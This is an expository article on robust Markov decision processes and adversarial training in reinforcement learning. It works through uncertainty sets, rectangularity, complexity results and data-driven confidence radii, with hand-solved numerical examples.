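# Robust Markov decision processes and adversarial training for reinforcement learning under disturbances, and why broad uncertainty sets make policies overly conservative

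## Decisions under a model that may be wrong

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for decision rules that still work when the world behaves differently from the model used to find them. It has two main methods. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single best estimate of how the world responds to actions with a set of estimates, and the planner prepares for the worst of them. In adversarial training, a second program disturbs the learning program during training. In both methods, the designer decides in advance how bad the disturbance may get. Both build on the ordinary Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice from the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used it for problems such as managing inventories.

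### The ordinary problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, a transition kernel and a discount factor. The reward r(s, a, s′) is the number received when action a takes the system from state s to state s′. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

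A policy π is a rule that says which action, or which probabilities over actions, to take in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

and its value function v(s) is the same expectation for a start in state s. The kernel appears in the notation for a reason. A policy has no return of its own, only a return under some kernel, and if the kernel is wrong then so is the figure.

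The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

The value of a state is the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. One can solve these equations, one per state, by starting from any guess and repeatedly computing the right-hand sides; each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum. It needs no memory or randomization, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. All of these properties can fail when the kernel is uncertain.

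Julien Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contain an example small enough to solve by hand. It has three states: a start s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. Leaving G earns 1 and every other move earns nothing. The system always returns to s₀ from G and B. The only choice is at s₀, where action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise, while action a₂ has the two probabilities swapped. Suppose the best estimate of p is 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then a₁ is the better action, and the Bellman equation for s₀ becomes v(s₀) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 v(s₀), which gives v(s₀) ≈ 3.79. Always taking a₂ would earn about 0.95. But if the true p is 0.3, always taking a₁ earns about 1.42, while always taking a₂ would earn about 3.32.

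### Learning in a simulator

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the kernel as an explicit table, which reinforcement learning does not need. The learner tries an action, observes the reward and the next state, and corrects its estimates. A common correction uses the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which compares the current estimate V(s) with one based on one more step of experience. If the learner in the example has V(s₀) = 3 and V(G) = 4, and a move from s₀ ends in G, the error is 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the learner raises V(s₀) by some fraction of that. It must also try actions that look inferior from time to time, since it has no estimate for an action it has never tried. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, and many methods adjust the policy's parameters directly.

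Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of experience, including many failures, so it usually happens in a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once, and credit the approach with drone-racing policies that beat human champions. But a simulator is itself a model. Most simulators model a motor as delivering torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones. Few include the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a robot close to its limits has less torque available than it had in training. Contact is modeled even less accurately. Real materials deform, stick and slip, but simulators replace this behavior with points and springs to save computing time.

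These errors are more damaging than their size suggests, for two reasons. First, a policy trained in a simulator will tend to exploit any quirk that yields reward, so its high score partly measures the quirk. Second, errors accumulate. *Closing the Reality Gap*, a 2026 paper on robotic grasping, describes how a policy that meets unfamiliar conditions drifts into states where its learned values are no longer accurate, acts badly there, and drifts further.

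Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real processes, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's returns in the two. The distinction is useful because nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, and a policy that is insensitive to the remaining differences may not need it removed. Insensitivity is worth having only together with a good return, so the survey's definition of the goal of transfer as minimizing the performance gap cannot be right if taken literally. A robot that stands still in both the simulator and the laboratory has no performance gap. Much of the difficulty with robust methods comes from how easily they can gain insensitivity by sacrificing return.

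### Where disturbances enter

The nominal model is the designer's single best estimate of the kernel, or the simulator as it runs undisturbed. A disturbance is any departure from it, and Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks, lay out where in each step one can occur. The system is in state s, but the policy may receive a distorted reading s̃, because of sensor noise or delay. The policy chooses an action a on the strength of that reading. The machinery may then execute a slightly different action ã. Finally the next state follows from s and ã under a kernel that may differ from the nominal one, because a limb is heavier than the model assumed or the wind has risen. So a disturbance can affect the observation, the executed action or the dynamics. (The benchmark also allows for corrupted rewards, which matter to a learner but not to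 a finished policy.)

The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that each of these changes the transition probabilities the policy faces. In the three-state example, suppose that the machinery carries out the wrong action one time in ten. Choosing a₁ then leads to G with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, exactly as if the machinery were perfect and p were 0.74. The equivalence is looser for observations, because a false reading can make two different states look the same, and a policy that receives only the reading cannot treat them differently, however accurate the model of the dynamics is.

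A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether a disturbance is random or the most harmful one available. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, a 2026 study, includes both kinds in one model. Its policies use PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, to decide when to treat a patient. The measurement error at each visit is random, with every value between −ε and ε equally likely. The patient's response to treatment is subject to an adversary, which in any month may replace the transition kernel with another from a fixed set. The size of that set corresponds to the expected fraction of months in which the adversary is in control.

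Random and adversarial errors have very different effects, even when both are bounded by ε. Independent random errors tend to cancel, so the average of twelve such PSA readings is typically off by only about a sixth of ε. An adversary can push all twelve readings in the same direction, making the average off by the full ε. Random error with a known distribution also requires no new principle, because the designer can add it to the model and maximize the expected return as before.

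Sometimes the adversary is real, as when someone feeds false images to a camera. More often there is no opponent, and the adversary is a way to reason about unknown conditions. For example, a designer who does not know the friction a robot will encounter and has no trustworthy probabilities for it can still ask how the policy would perform if friction took the worst value within some range.

### Choosing the best worst case

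Asking that question of every policy, and keeping the one with the best answer, is the maximin principle. Let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set, the collection of kernels that the designer wants to guard against. The robust problem is then

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is a policy's worst-case return, and the outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. Robust MDP methods solve this max-min problem with a modified Bellman equation that replaces the estimated transition with the worst one in the uncertainty set. Adversarial training approximates the max-min problem by training a second policy as the opponent. The disturbances it covers are usually not changes to the transition kernel.

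The minimax principle is much older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it into statistics in 1939 and later connected it to game theory. His *Statistical Decision Functions* uses results on two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to show that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) examined several rival criteria through their axioms. Robust optimization applies Wald's idea to planning problems with uncertain coefficients. The planner commits to a plan, an imagined opponent picks the worst coefficients for it from a given set, and the best plan is the one with the best worst-case result. Engineers developed something similar in the 1980s with H-infinity control, which designs a controller to minimize the largest possible ratio between the size of the system's errors and the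 size of the disturbance that causes them. If the controller keeps that ratio below some number g, the system stays stable under any modelling error smaller than 1/g. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this approach into reinforcement learning in 2005 by adding an external adversary.

A maximin policy's guarantee holds only for models in the uncertainty set. In the three-state example, the estimate is still p = 0.8, and the radius is the greatest error in p that the designer allows for. With a radius of 0.2, p can be as low as 0.6. Action a₁ is still better everywhere in that range, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one and guarantees an expected return of 2.84 without any loss under the estimate. But if the true p is 0.3, the policy's expected return is 1.42, half the guaranteed value.

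The natural response is to widen the set. With a radius of 0.5, p can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and neither action is safe any longer. Among policies that look only at the current state, the one with the best worst case tosses a fair coin between a₁ and a₂. It earns 2.37 whatever p is, so it has no performance gap across the set. This is an improvement if p is 0.3, but if the estimate of 0.8 was right, the coin toss gives up more than a third of the return. That loss comes only from the designer's choice to guard against more values of p.

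Larger problems show the same pattern. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes worst-case policies as prone to be overly conservative, with mediocre performance across all the models in the set in exchange for a better minimum, and adds that an ordinary policy does better when the nominal model is already close to reality. Performance therefore depends heavily on how the designer chooses the set. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point, describing early sets built from simple bounds or intervals as a poor match for the errors that models really have. Simple bounds are still common. According to *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026), most work relies on a single kind of norm bound, very often one that lets every component of an observation shift by up to the same fixed amount. Such a set can include combinations of errors that no real sensor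 would produce and still miss a large fault in one component, which leaves the policy needlessly cautious but still vulnerable to that fault.

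## Robust Markov decision processes: planning against the worst transition probabilities

A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over an uncertainty set 𝒫. The planner moves first and commits to a policy π. An adversary who knows π then picks the kernel in 𝒫 that is worst for it, and the system runs under that kernel from then on. The planner knows the rewards. (Uncertain rewards make an easier problem, because the return is linear in them, whereas a change in one transition probability alters how often the system visits every later state.)

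How hard the problem is depends on the shape of 𝒫. For some sets, solving it takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning. For others, no known method can efficiently compute even the worst-case return of a fixed policy.

### From Satia and Lave to rectangular sets

Grand-Clément dates the first paper on robust MDPs, by Satia and Lave, to 1973. They assumed that an adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, and noted that the result resembled the two-player stochastic games Lloyd Shapley had introduced twenty years earlier. They used linear inequalities to define the permitted probabilities. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar complained that neither they nor their immediate successors explained where the inequalities should come from, and that solving the resulting problem took at least ten times the work of ordinary planning.

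The journal version of Iyengar's report (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) answered both complaints. Both built their uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions around the estimated probabilities, so that the data determine the radius. Both also found that robust planning with such sets takes little extra computation. According to Iyengar, the computation increases by a factor that typically grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already reported in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that their algorithm had the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

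The two teams worked independently. In his report, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but objects that they had written down a robust Bellman equation without showing that any policy attains its solution. Proving that requires an assumption about which choices the adversary may combine. Iyengar took this assumption and its name, rectangularity, from the economists Epstein and Schneider.

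In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used a weaker form of the assumption. They constructed a region from a record of past transitions that contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − β, then found the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. With probability at least 1 − β, the policy's actual expected return is no lower than this worst-case return. They also proved that the problem is intractable for sets without such structure.

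### Why arbitrary sets are hard

Even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a round trip along given one-way roads can visit each of n towns exactly once.

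The proof turns each town into a state with a single action, so the policy has no choices to make. The system starts in town s₀, which gives a reward of 1 at every visit, and the other towns give no reward. The set 𝒫 contains every kernel under which the system moves only along existing roads and the probabilities of moving into each town, summed over all the towns it could come from, equal 1. The condition on the sums means that the system visits every town on its route equally often in the long run, so the average time between visits to s₀ is at most n steps.

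The adversary minimizes the return by making those visits as rare and as late as possible. Its best possible result is a visit exactly every n steps, which gives a return of 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ). Irregular visits with the same average gap would give a higher return, because discounting makes an early visit gain more than an equally late one loses. So the adversary can reach 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the system takes n steps to come back every time, which requires a round trip through all the towns. Random moves do not help the adversary, because any kernel in this set is a mixture of deterministic ones, and each of those would have to make the round trip too. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91 if the round trip exists and higher if it does not. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether the round trip exists.

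The second condition makes this set difficult because it ties the probabilities out of one town to those out of all the others. The adversary therefore cannot choose the probabilities for one town without considering the rest.

Ties between states also destroy a convenient property of ordinary MDPs, that one policy is best wherever the system starts. A small example, again from Grand-Clément, shows how. Only the first reward counts, and the same unknown number p, anywhere between 0 and 1, governs two states X and Y. In X, the best action pays 1 − p on average. In Y, the planner can choose between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 2p − 1 on average. If the system is certain to start in Y, the planner should play safe, since the gamble could cost as much as 1. Now let the system start in X or Y with equal probability. Playing safe in Y then guarantees nothing at all, because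 the adversary can set p = 1 and make X worthless. Gambling half the time in Y guarantees 0.25, since the average payment is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = 0.25

whatever p is. The gamble works as insurance that pays off when X does not. As a result, the right action in Y depends on how likely the system was to start in X, although X has no influence on anything that happens once the system is in Y.

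Finding the best policy for a given kernel is easy, but finding the worst kernel for a given policy can be NP-hard, even though the policy and the kernel play nearly the same part in the formula for the return. Both only help determine the rewards and transition probabilities. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the sets of available choices, since the planner can combine any action in one state with any action in another, while the adversary in these examples cannot choose transition probabilities independently across states.

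### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity gives the adversary that freedom. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states,

𝒫 = ×ₛ 𝒫ₛ,

where 𝒫ₛ contains the permitted transition probabilities out of state s, for all its actions together. There is a simple test. Take any two kernels in the set, copy the probabilities for some of the states from one and those for the remaining states from the other, and check that the result still belongs to the set.

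An (s,a)-rectangular set splits further, into a product over state-action pairs:

𝒫 = ×₍ₛ,ₐ₎ 𝒫ₛₐ.

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary also chooses separately for each action. The set 𝒫ₛₐ is usually a ball containing every distribution over next states within a radius ε of the nominal one. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the converse is false. In the three-state example of the previous section, action a₁ leads from s₀ to the good state G with probability p, and a₂ does so with probability 1 − p. Transitions from the other states don't depend on p, so the set is s-rectangular. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because the adversary cannot make a₁ worse without making a₂ better.

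Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain the two assumptions by whether the adversary sees the planner's action before choosing the transition probabilities. It does under (s,a)-rectangularity but not under s-rectangularity, which makes the s-rectangular adversary weaker and the resulting policies generally less conservative.

Real unknowns often have neither form. The friction of a floor, for example, affects a robot in every position, but a rectangular set lets it be high in one spot and low in the next, which adds pessimism. Rectangularity is appealing because it makes computation easier, but Iyengar calls it "a sort of independence assumption" and warns that it is not always appropriate.

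### The adversary's own decision process

Fix a policy π again, this time with an s-rectangular set. The adversary now faces a problem with a familiar structure. In each state it picks an element of 𝒫ₛ, it receives the negative of the planner's expected reward, and the system moves on according to the probabilities that it picked. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the "actions" are transition probabilities. There may be infinitely many of them, but the standard theory still applies as long as 𝒫ₛ is closed. It follows that some single kernel is worst for π from every starting state at once, and that the worst-case values satisfy a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

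v(s) = min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary gains nothing from memory either. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* that even if it can choose new transition probabilities at every step based on the whole history, it does no better than with one fixed choice for each state and action.

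Putting the planner's choice back in front of the minimum gives the robust Bellman operator T. For an (s,a)-rectangular set it is

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

For an s-rectangular set, the maximum is over probability distributions on actions, and the minimum is over 𝒫ₛ. Robust value iteration starts from any guess v and applies T repeatedly.

Robust value iteration converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. Suppose two value estimates v and w differ by at most d in any state. For a given action and a given distribution over next states, the discounted expectations computed from v and w differ by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the minimum over distributions cannot widen this gap, because if each number in one list is within γd of its counterpart in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists also differ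 by at most γd. The same holds for the maximum over actions. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

The sweeps can stop once the values change very little. With γ = 0.9, if a sweep changes no value by more than 0.001, the values before the sweep were within 0.01 of the correct ones, and the policy that attains the maxima in that sweep has a worst-case return at most 0.18 below the best possible.

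The convergence argument does not use rectangularity, so the iteration converges for any closed set, but without rectangularity it may converge to the wrong value. T takes the minimum in each state separately, which effectively replaces the set with the smallest rectangular set containing it. In the example with X and Y, T lets p be 1 in X and 0 in Y, and gives a value of 0 where the true guarantee is 0.25. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) likewise conclude that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only tractable ones when rewards are unrestricted, though some sets that link several states remain tractable for rewards of a special form.

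### One robust update by hand

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, whose current values are 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The nominal expectation is

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5.

Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.4, meaning that the absolute changes in the three probabilities may add up to at most 0.4. Probability taken from one state has to go to another, so each unit moved counts twice, and the adversary can move 0.2 in total. Moving it from the best state to the worst does the most damage, as this costs 10 per unit, whereas a move from the middle state to the worst costs only 5. The worst distribution is therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an expectation of

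0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.5.

With a larger radius, the adversary removes all the probability from the best state first, then takes from the next best. At a radius of 1.4 it can move 0.7 of the probability, all 0.6 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, and the expectation falls to 1. The update takes little computation because an algorithm only has to sort the next states by value and work down the list.

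The update can change which action the planner chooses. Let the immediate reward be 1 and γ = 0.9. The nominal value of the action is 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75, and its robust value is 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95. Suppose a second action also has an immediate reward of 1 but leads with certainty to a state with value 6, so both its nominal and robust values are 6.4. An ordinary planner takes the first action, while a robust planner takes the second. The worst distribution also depends on the current values of the next states, so the algorithm must recompute it in every sweep.

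### When the best policy has to randomize

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, some optimal policy is deterministic. The adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities for each action separately, so each action has its own worst-case value. Randomizing over actions only averages these values, and the average cannot exceed the largest. In the game, the adversary sees the action before it responds, so the planner gains nothing by being unpredictable.

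Randomizing can help when the adversary has to choose the transition probabilities before the agent acts. In the previous section's example, p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and a value that hurt one action helped the other. A fair coin toss between a₁ and a₂ therefore earned 2.37 whatever p was, and no deterministic rule that looks only at the current state could guarantee as much. If the two actions' chances of reaching G can vary separately, the uncertainty set becomes (s,a)-rectangular. The adversary can then give a₁ its lowest chance, 0.3, and a₂ its lowest chance, 0, at the same time. The coin toss now guarantees only 0.71, and the best policy is to always take a₁, which guarantees 1.42.

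For s-rectangular sets that are also closed and convex, Grand-Clément proves that some policy without memory is optimal from every starting state, though it may have to randomize. The value is then the same whether the planner or the adversary chooses first. In the coin-toss example, an adversary who had to reveal p first would choose 0.5, which makes the two actions equally good, and the planner's best reply would again earn 2.37. Convexity is necessary because, if the set contains only a few separate kernels, a policy that remembers the past can work out which of them it faces and do better than any policy without memory.

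In each state, a policy never needs to mix more actions than the dimension of 𝒫ₛ plus one, which is two in the coin-toss example. However, the exact probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two states, a discount factor of ½ and whole numbers everywhere else, in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

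Randomization also has a practical drawback: a doctor may find it hard to explain why a random number decided between two treatments. An (s,a)-rectangular set avoids this problem. Its updates also take less computation, because they need one minimization per action, while an s-rectangular update has to solve a small game in every state. These advantages help explain why (s,a)-rectangular sets are so common even where the s-rectangular assumption fits the facts better.

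### Exact solutions: results from 2025 and 2026

Value iteration may only approach the exact solution, but the main alternative, policy iteration, can reach it and stop. Policy iteration computes the worst-case values of the current policy by solving the adversary's decision process, switches each state to the action that is best against the worst case under those values, and repeats until no action changes. Researchers have long known that this method works, but they did not know how many rounds it could take.

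The strongest kind of bound, a strongly polynomial one, limits the number of arithmetic operations by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Ye proved such a bound for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor in 2011. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) extended it to (s,a)-rectangular sets that limit the largest change in any single probability. A few months later, Asadi and colleagues added L1 sets like the one in the worked example. Their proof first bounds the number of policies the algorithm goes through, which for any closed set and a fixed discount factor grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. It then bounds the computation needed to find the worst case for each policy. For L1 and L∞ sets with n states, a second round of policy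 iteration, over the adversary's choices, finishes within about n³ log² n steps.

This treatment is hard to extend to rounder sets, as the worked example shows. If the Euclidean distance, L2, replaces the L1 distance and the radius is 0.2, the worst-case expectation becomes 7.5 − √2, or about 6.09. With many states, the exact value can involve a sum of many such roots. Computer scientists have looked since 1976 for a polynomial-time method to decide whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, and none was known when Asadi and colleagues wrote. They prove that for every whole number p above 1, deciding whether a policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold under an Lₚ set is at least as hard as the corresponding problem with p-th roots. This result concerns exact comparisons. Value iteration with L2 sets still converges at rate γ, and an error in the sixth decimal place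 rarely matters when the radius itself is a rough estimate.

Uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities, the form that Satia and Lave used, avoid roots. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, show that when such sets are (s,a)-rectangular, a single linear program of moderate size computes the worst-case return of a deterministic policy. In the example of the towns and roads, linear constraints across states made the same task NP-hard. With a fixed discount factor, policy iteration then finds the best policy in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every discount factor would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games on graphs for which no such algorithm was known at the time of the paper. For s-rectangular sets, where the policy may need to randomize, Suilen and Pérez could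 show only that the problem is solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which allows for very long running times.

In their experiments, policy iteration took about 15 seconds on a robust problem with 625 states, and a version of value iteration took 333. With 10,000 states, the times were 392 and 5,298 seconds. With 160,000 states, value iteration hit the two-hour limit and policy iteration ran out of memory, because it solves one very large linear program, whereas value iteration solves many small ones. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use the old connection with stochastic games but avoid building the game explicitly. Their prototype can solve robust problems with a million states in under a minute, and it gives a bound on the remaining error at any point in the computation.

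### Learning the update from samples

All of these algorithms need the nominal probabilities as a table. A reinforcement learner has only samples, typically from a simulator that runs the nominal model, and none of them come from the worst kernel. The ordinary update still works with these samples because the expected value of the next state is an average. The learner can use the value of whichever state it reaches, and the errors cancel over time.

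A learner that treats each observed next state as if it were the whole nominal distribution gets the wrong worst-case value, because that value is not a plain average over next states. In the worked example, the adversary can then move 0.2 of the probability from the observed state to the worst one, so the learner records 8 when it reaches the state worth 10, 4 when it reaches the state worth 5, and 0 otherwise. In the long run these records average 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6. The correct value is 5.5, so the learner overestimates its worst case however long it trains. The error arises because an adversary that acts on one outcome at a time has to take the same fraction of probability from each state instead of taking it all from the best one.

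One remedy is to draw many next states from the same state and action, estimate the distribution, and solve the small minimization using that estimate. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows. This is easy in a simulator that can return to any state, but a physical robot can seldom do so. Another remedy is to choose a set for which a single sample is enough. Suppose the set contains every mixture of the nominal distribution, with weight 0.8, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight 0.2. Its worst case is 0.8 times the nominal expectation plus 0.2 times the lowest value of any state, here 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6. The learner can estimate this without bias from one observed next state and a running record of the lowest value. However, this set gives a different guarantee, since it leaves out the distribution that produced 5.5.

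## Choosing the uncertainty set from data

A robust planner optimizes against whatever uncertainty set it is given, so the designer does much of the modeling before any algorithm runs. The designer has to choose a nominal kernel, a measure of distance from it, a radius, and the states and actions where the kernel may deviate. The usual nominal kernel is the table of transition frequencies observed in past data. If an action led to state G in 80 of 100 trials, the nominal probability of G is 0.8.

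The radius need not be the same everywhere. A shop knows exactly how a delivery changes its stock but not how many customers will come, so only the demand needs a radius above zero. When the radius depends on the amount of data, an action that the record rarely contains gets a large one, and an action that it never contains might lead anywhere. (Sets for corrupted observations limit the error in the reading instead of the kernel.)

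### Distances between distributions

Grand-Clément's list of typical choices includes the L1, L2 and L∞ distances and the φ-divergences, such as the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences. Some designers use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the states are.

The previous section's worked example shows how the distance measures differ. Its three next states have values 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities p̄ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the size of two changes to p̄, one that moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst and one that moves 0.2 from the best state to the middle one. For the Wasserstein distance, the states are placed in a line in order of value, with neighbouring states one unit apart.

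| Distance | Formula | Best to worst | Best to middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Σ \|p − p̄\| | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L∞ | max \|p − p̄\| | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Σ p log(p/p̄) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Chi-square | Σ (p − p̄)²/p̄ | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein | least total of probability × distance moved | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two changes are the same size under L1 and L∞. The first is larger under Kullback-Leibler and chi-square because it triples a small probability, and under Wasserstein because it moves the probability further. The choice matters most for events missing from the data. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square become infinite if p gives any probability to a state whose nominal probability is zero, so their sets never contain a transition that nobody has observed. L1, L∞ and Wasserstein sets can contain such transitions. Wasserstein sets suit quantities like position or speed, where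 a small error usually means landing near the expected state, but the designer has to supply the distances between states.

### The percentile guarantee

The guarantee that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem obtained from their confidence region has a short proof, which works for any set 𝒫 that contains the true kernel P⁰ with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̂ be the robust policy for 𝒫 and z its worst-case return. Whenever P⁰ is in 𝒫,

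R(π̂, P⁰) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π̂, P) = z,

because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member. The true return is therefore at least z with probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality holds for every policy at once, so it does no harm that the planner chose π̂ after looking at the same data.

The probability concerns the kernel, not variation between runs, since R is already an average over runs. It also bounds the risk only from above. If P⁰ lies outside the set, the true return will often still exceed z, because most kernels outside the set are not especially bad for π̂.

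Ideally, the planner would skip the set and look directly for the policy whose return exceeds the highest possible threshold with probability 1 − δ. Optimizing this percentile criterion is NP-hard, but a robust MDP with a rectangular set gives a lower bound on it that can be computed quickly. Even a disappointing bound can help an organization decide to collect more data or keep its existing policy. The lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ is a valid lower bound for any policy and requires no data, so the difficulty is finding a bound close to the return the policy will actually earn.

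### The Hoeffding radius

The standard recipe for an L1 set uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Take one state-action pair with n recorded transitions, and pick any group of next states. The observed frequency of the group exceeds its true probability by more than ψ/2 with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2). The L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest such excess over all groups, and S states form 2ˢ groups. So the distance exceeds ψ with probability at most 2ˢ exp(−nψ²/2). For the whole kernel to lie in the set with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that each of the S × A pairs fails with probability at most δ/(SA). Solving for ψ gives

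ψ = √( (2/n) log(SA2ˢ/δ) ).

With 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 21.2. With n = 100 transitions for each state-action pair, the radius is 0.65, so the adversary can move about a third of the probability. With n = 10, the radius is 2.06. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so the set contains every distribution, regardless of the data. A radius of 0.1 requires about 4,250 transitions per pair, or 340,000 in all.

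Accepting more risk hardly shrinks the radius. Even with δ = 0.5, when the guarantee may fail half the time, the radius at n = 100 is still 0.62, because almost two thirds of the logarithm comes from 2ˢ. Russel and Petrik point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that this term makes the radius grow with the square root of the number of states. To keep the radius fixed, the number of transitions per state-action pair must therefore grow in proportion to S. The number of pairs also grows in proportion to S, so the whole dataset has to grow roughly with the square of S.

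The formula also ignores how few states an action may lead to. If the action leads to all 20 states with equal probability, the frequencies from 100 trials are typically about 0.34 from the truth. If it leads to only two states with equal probability, the typical error is 0.08, but the formula still gives 0.65. Russel and Petrik therefore forbid transitions that do not appear in the data. This makes the sets much smaller in problems where each action has few outcomes, but it can exclude transitions that are possible. A transition with a true probability of 0.02 has a 13 percent chance of never appearing in 100 trials.

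The radius can also be reduced when the designer knows in advance how the states rank in value, such as when more stock is never worse than less. The adversary then always moves probability down a known ranking, so only about S groups of states matter instead of 2ˢ, and the logarithm becomes log(S²A/δ). In the example, the radius at n = 100 falls from 0.65 to 0.46. Few problems have such a ranking, and Russel and Petrik use this set mainly to measure how much of the pessimism comes from the 2ˢ term.

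### Why a confidence region is larger than necessary

A set that contains the true kernel with probability 95 percent is sufficient for a 95 percent guarantee, but Russel and Petrik argue that the guarantee requires less. Their argument starts from a condition on a single value function, the robust values v̂ of the robust policy. Let v be the same policy's true values. If the worst-case update of v̂ is no higher than its update under the true kernel in every state, then v̂ is never higher than v. To see why, let m be the maximum of v̂ − v over all states. One update under the true kernel multiplies differences by at most γ, so m ≤ γm. Since γ is less than 1, m cannot be positive.

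The set therefore has to be pessimistic enough only for v̂. The preprint of Petrik and Russell's *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) explains that a confidence region gives a valid lower bound for all policies and all possible value functions simultaneously, although the planner will use just one of each.

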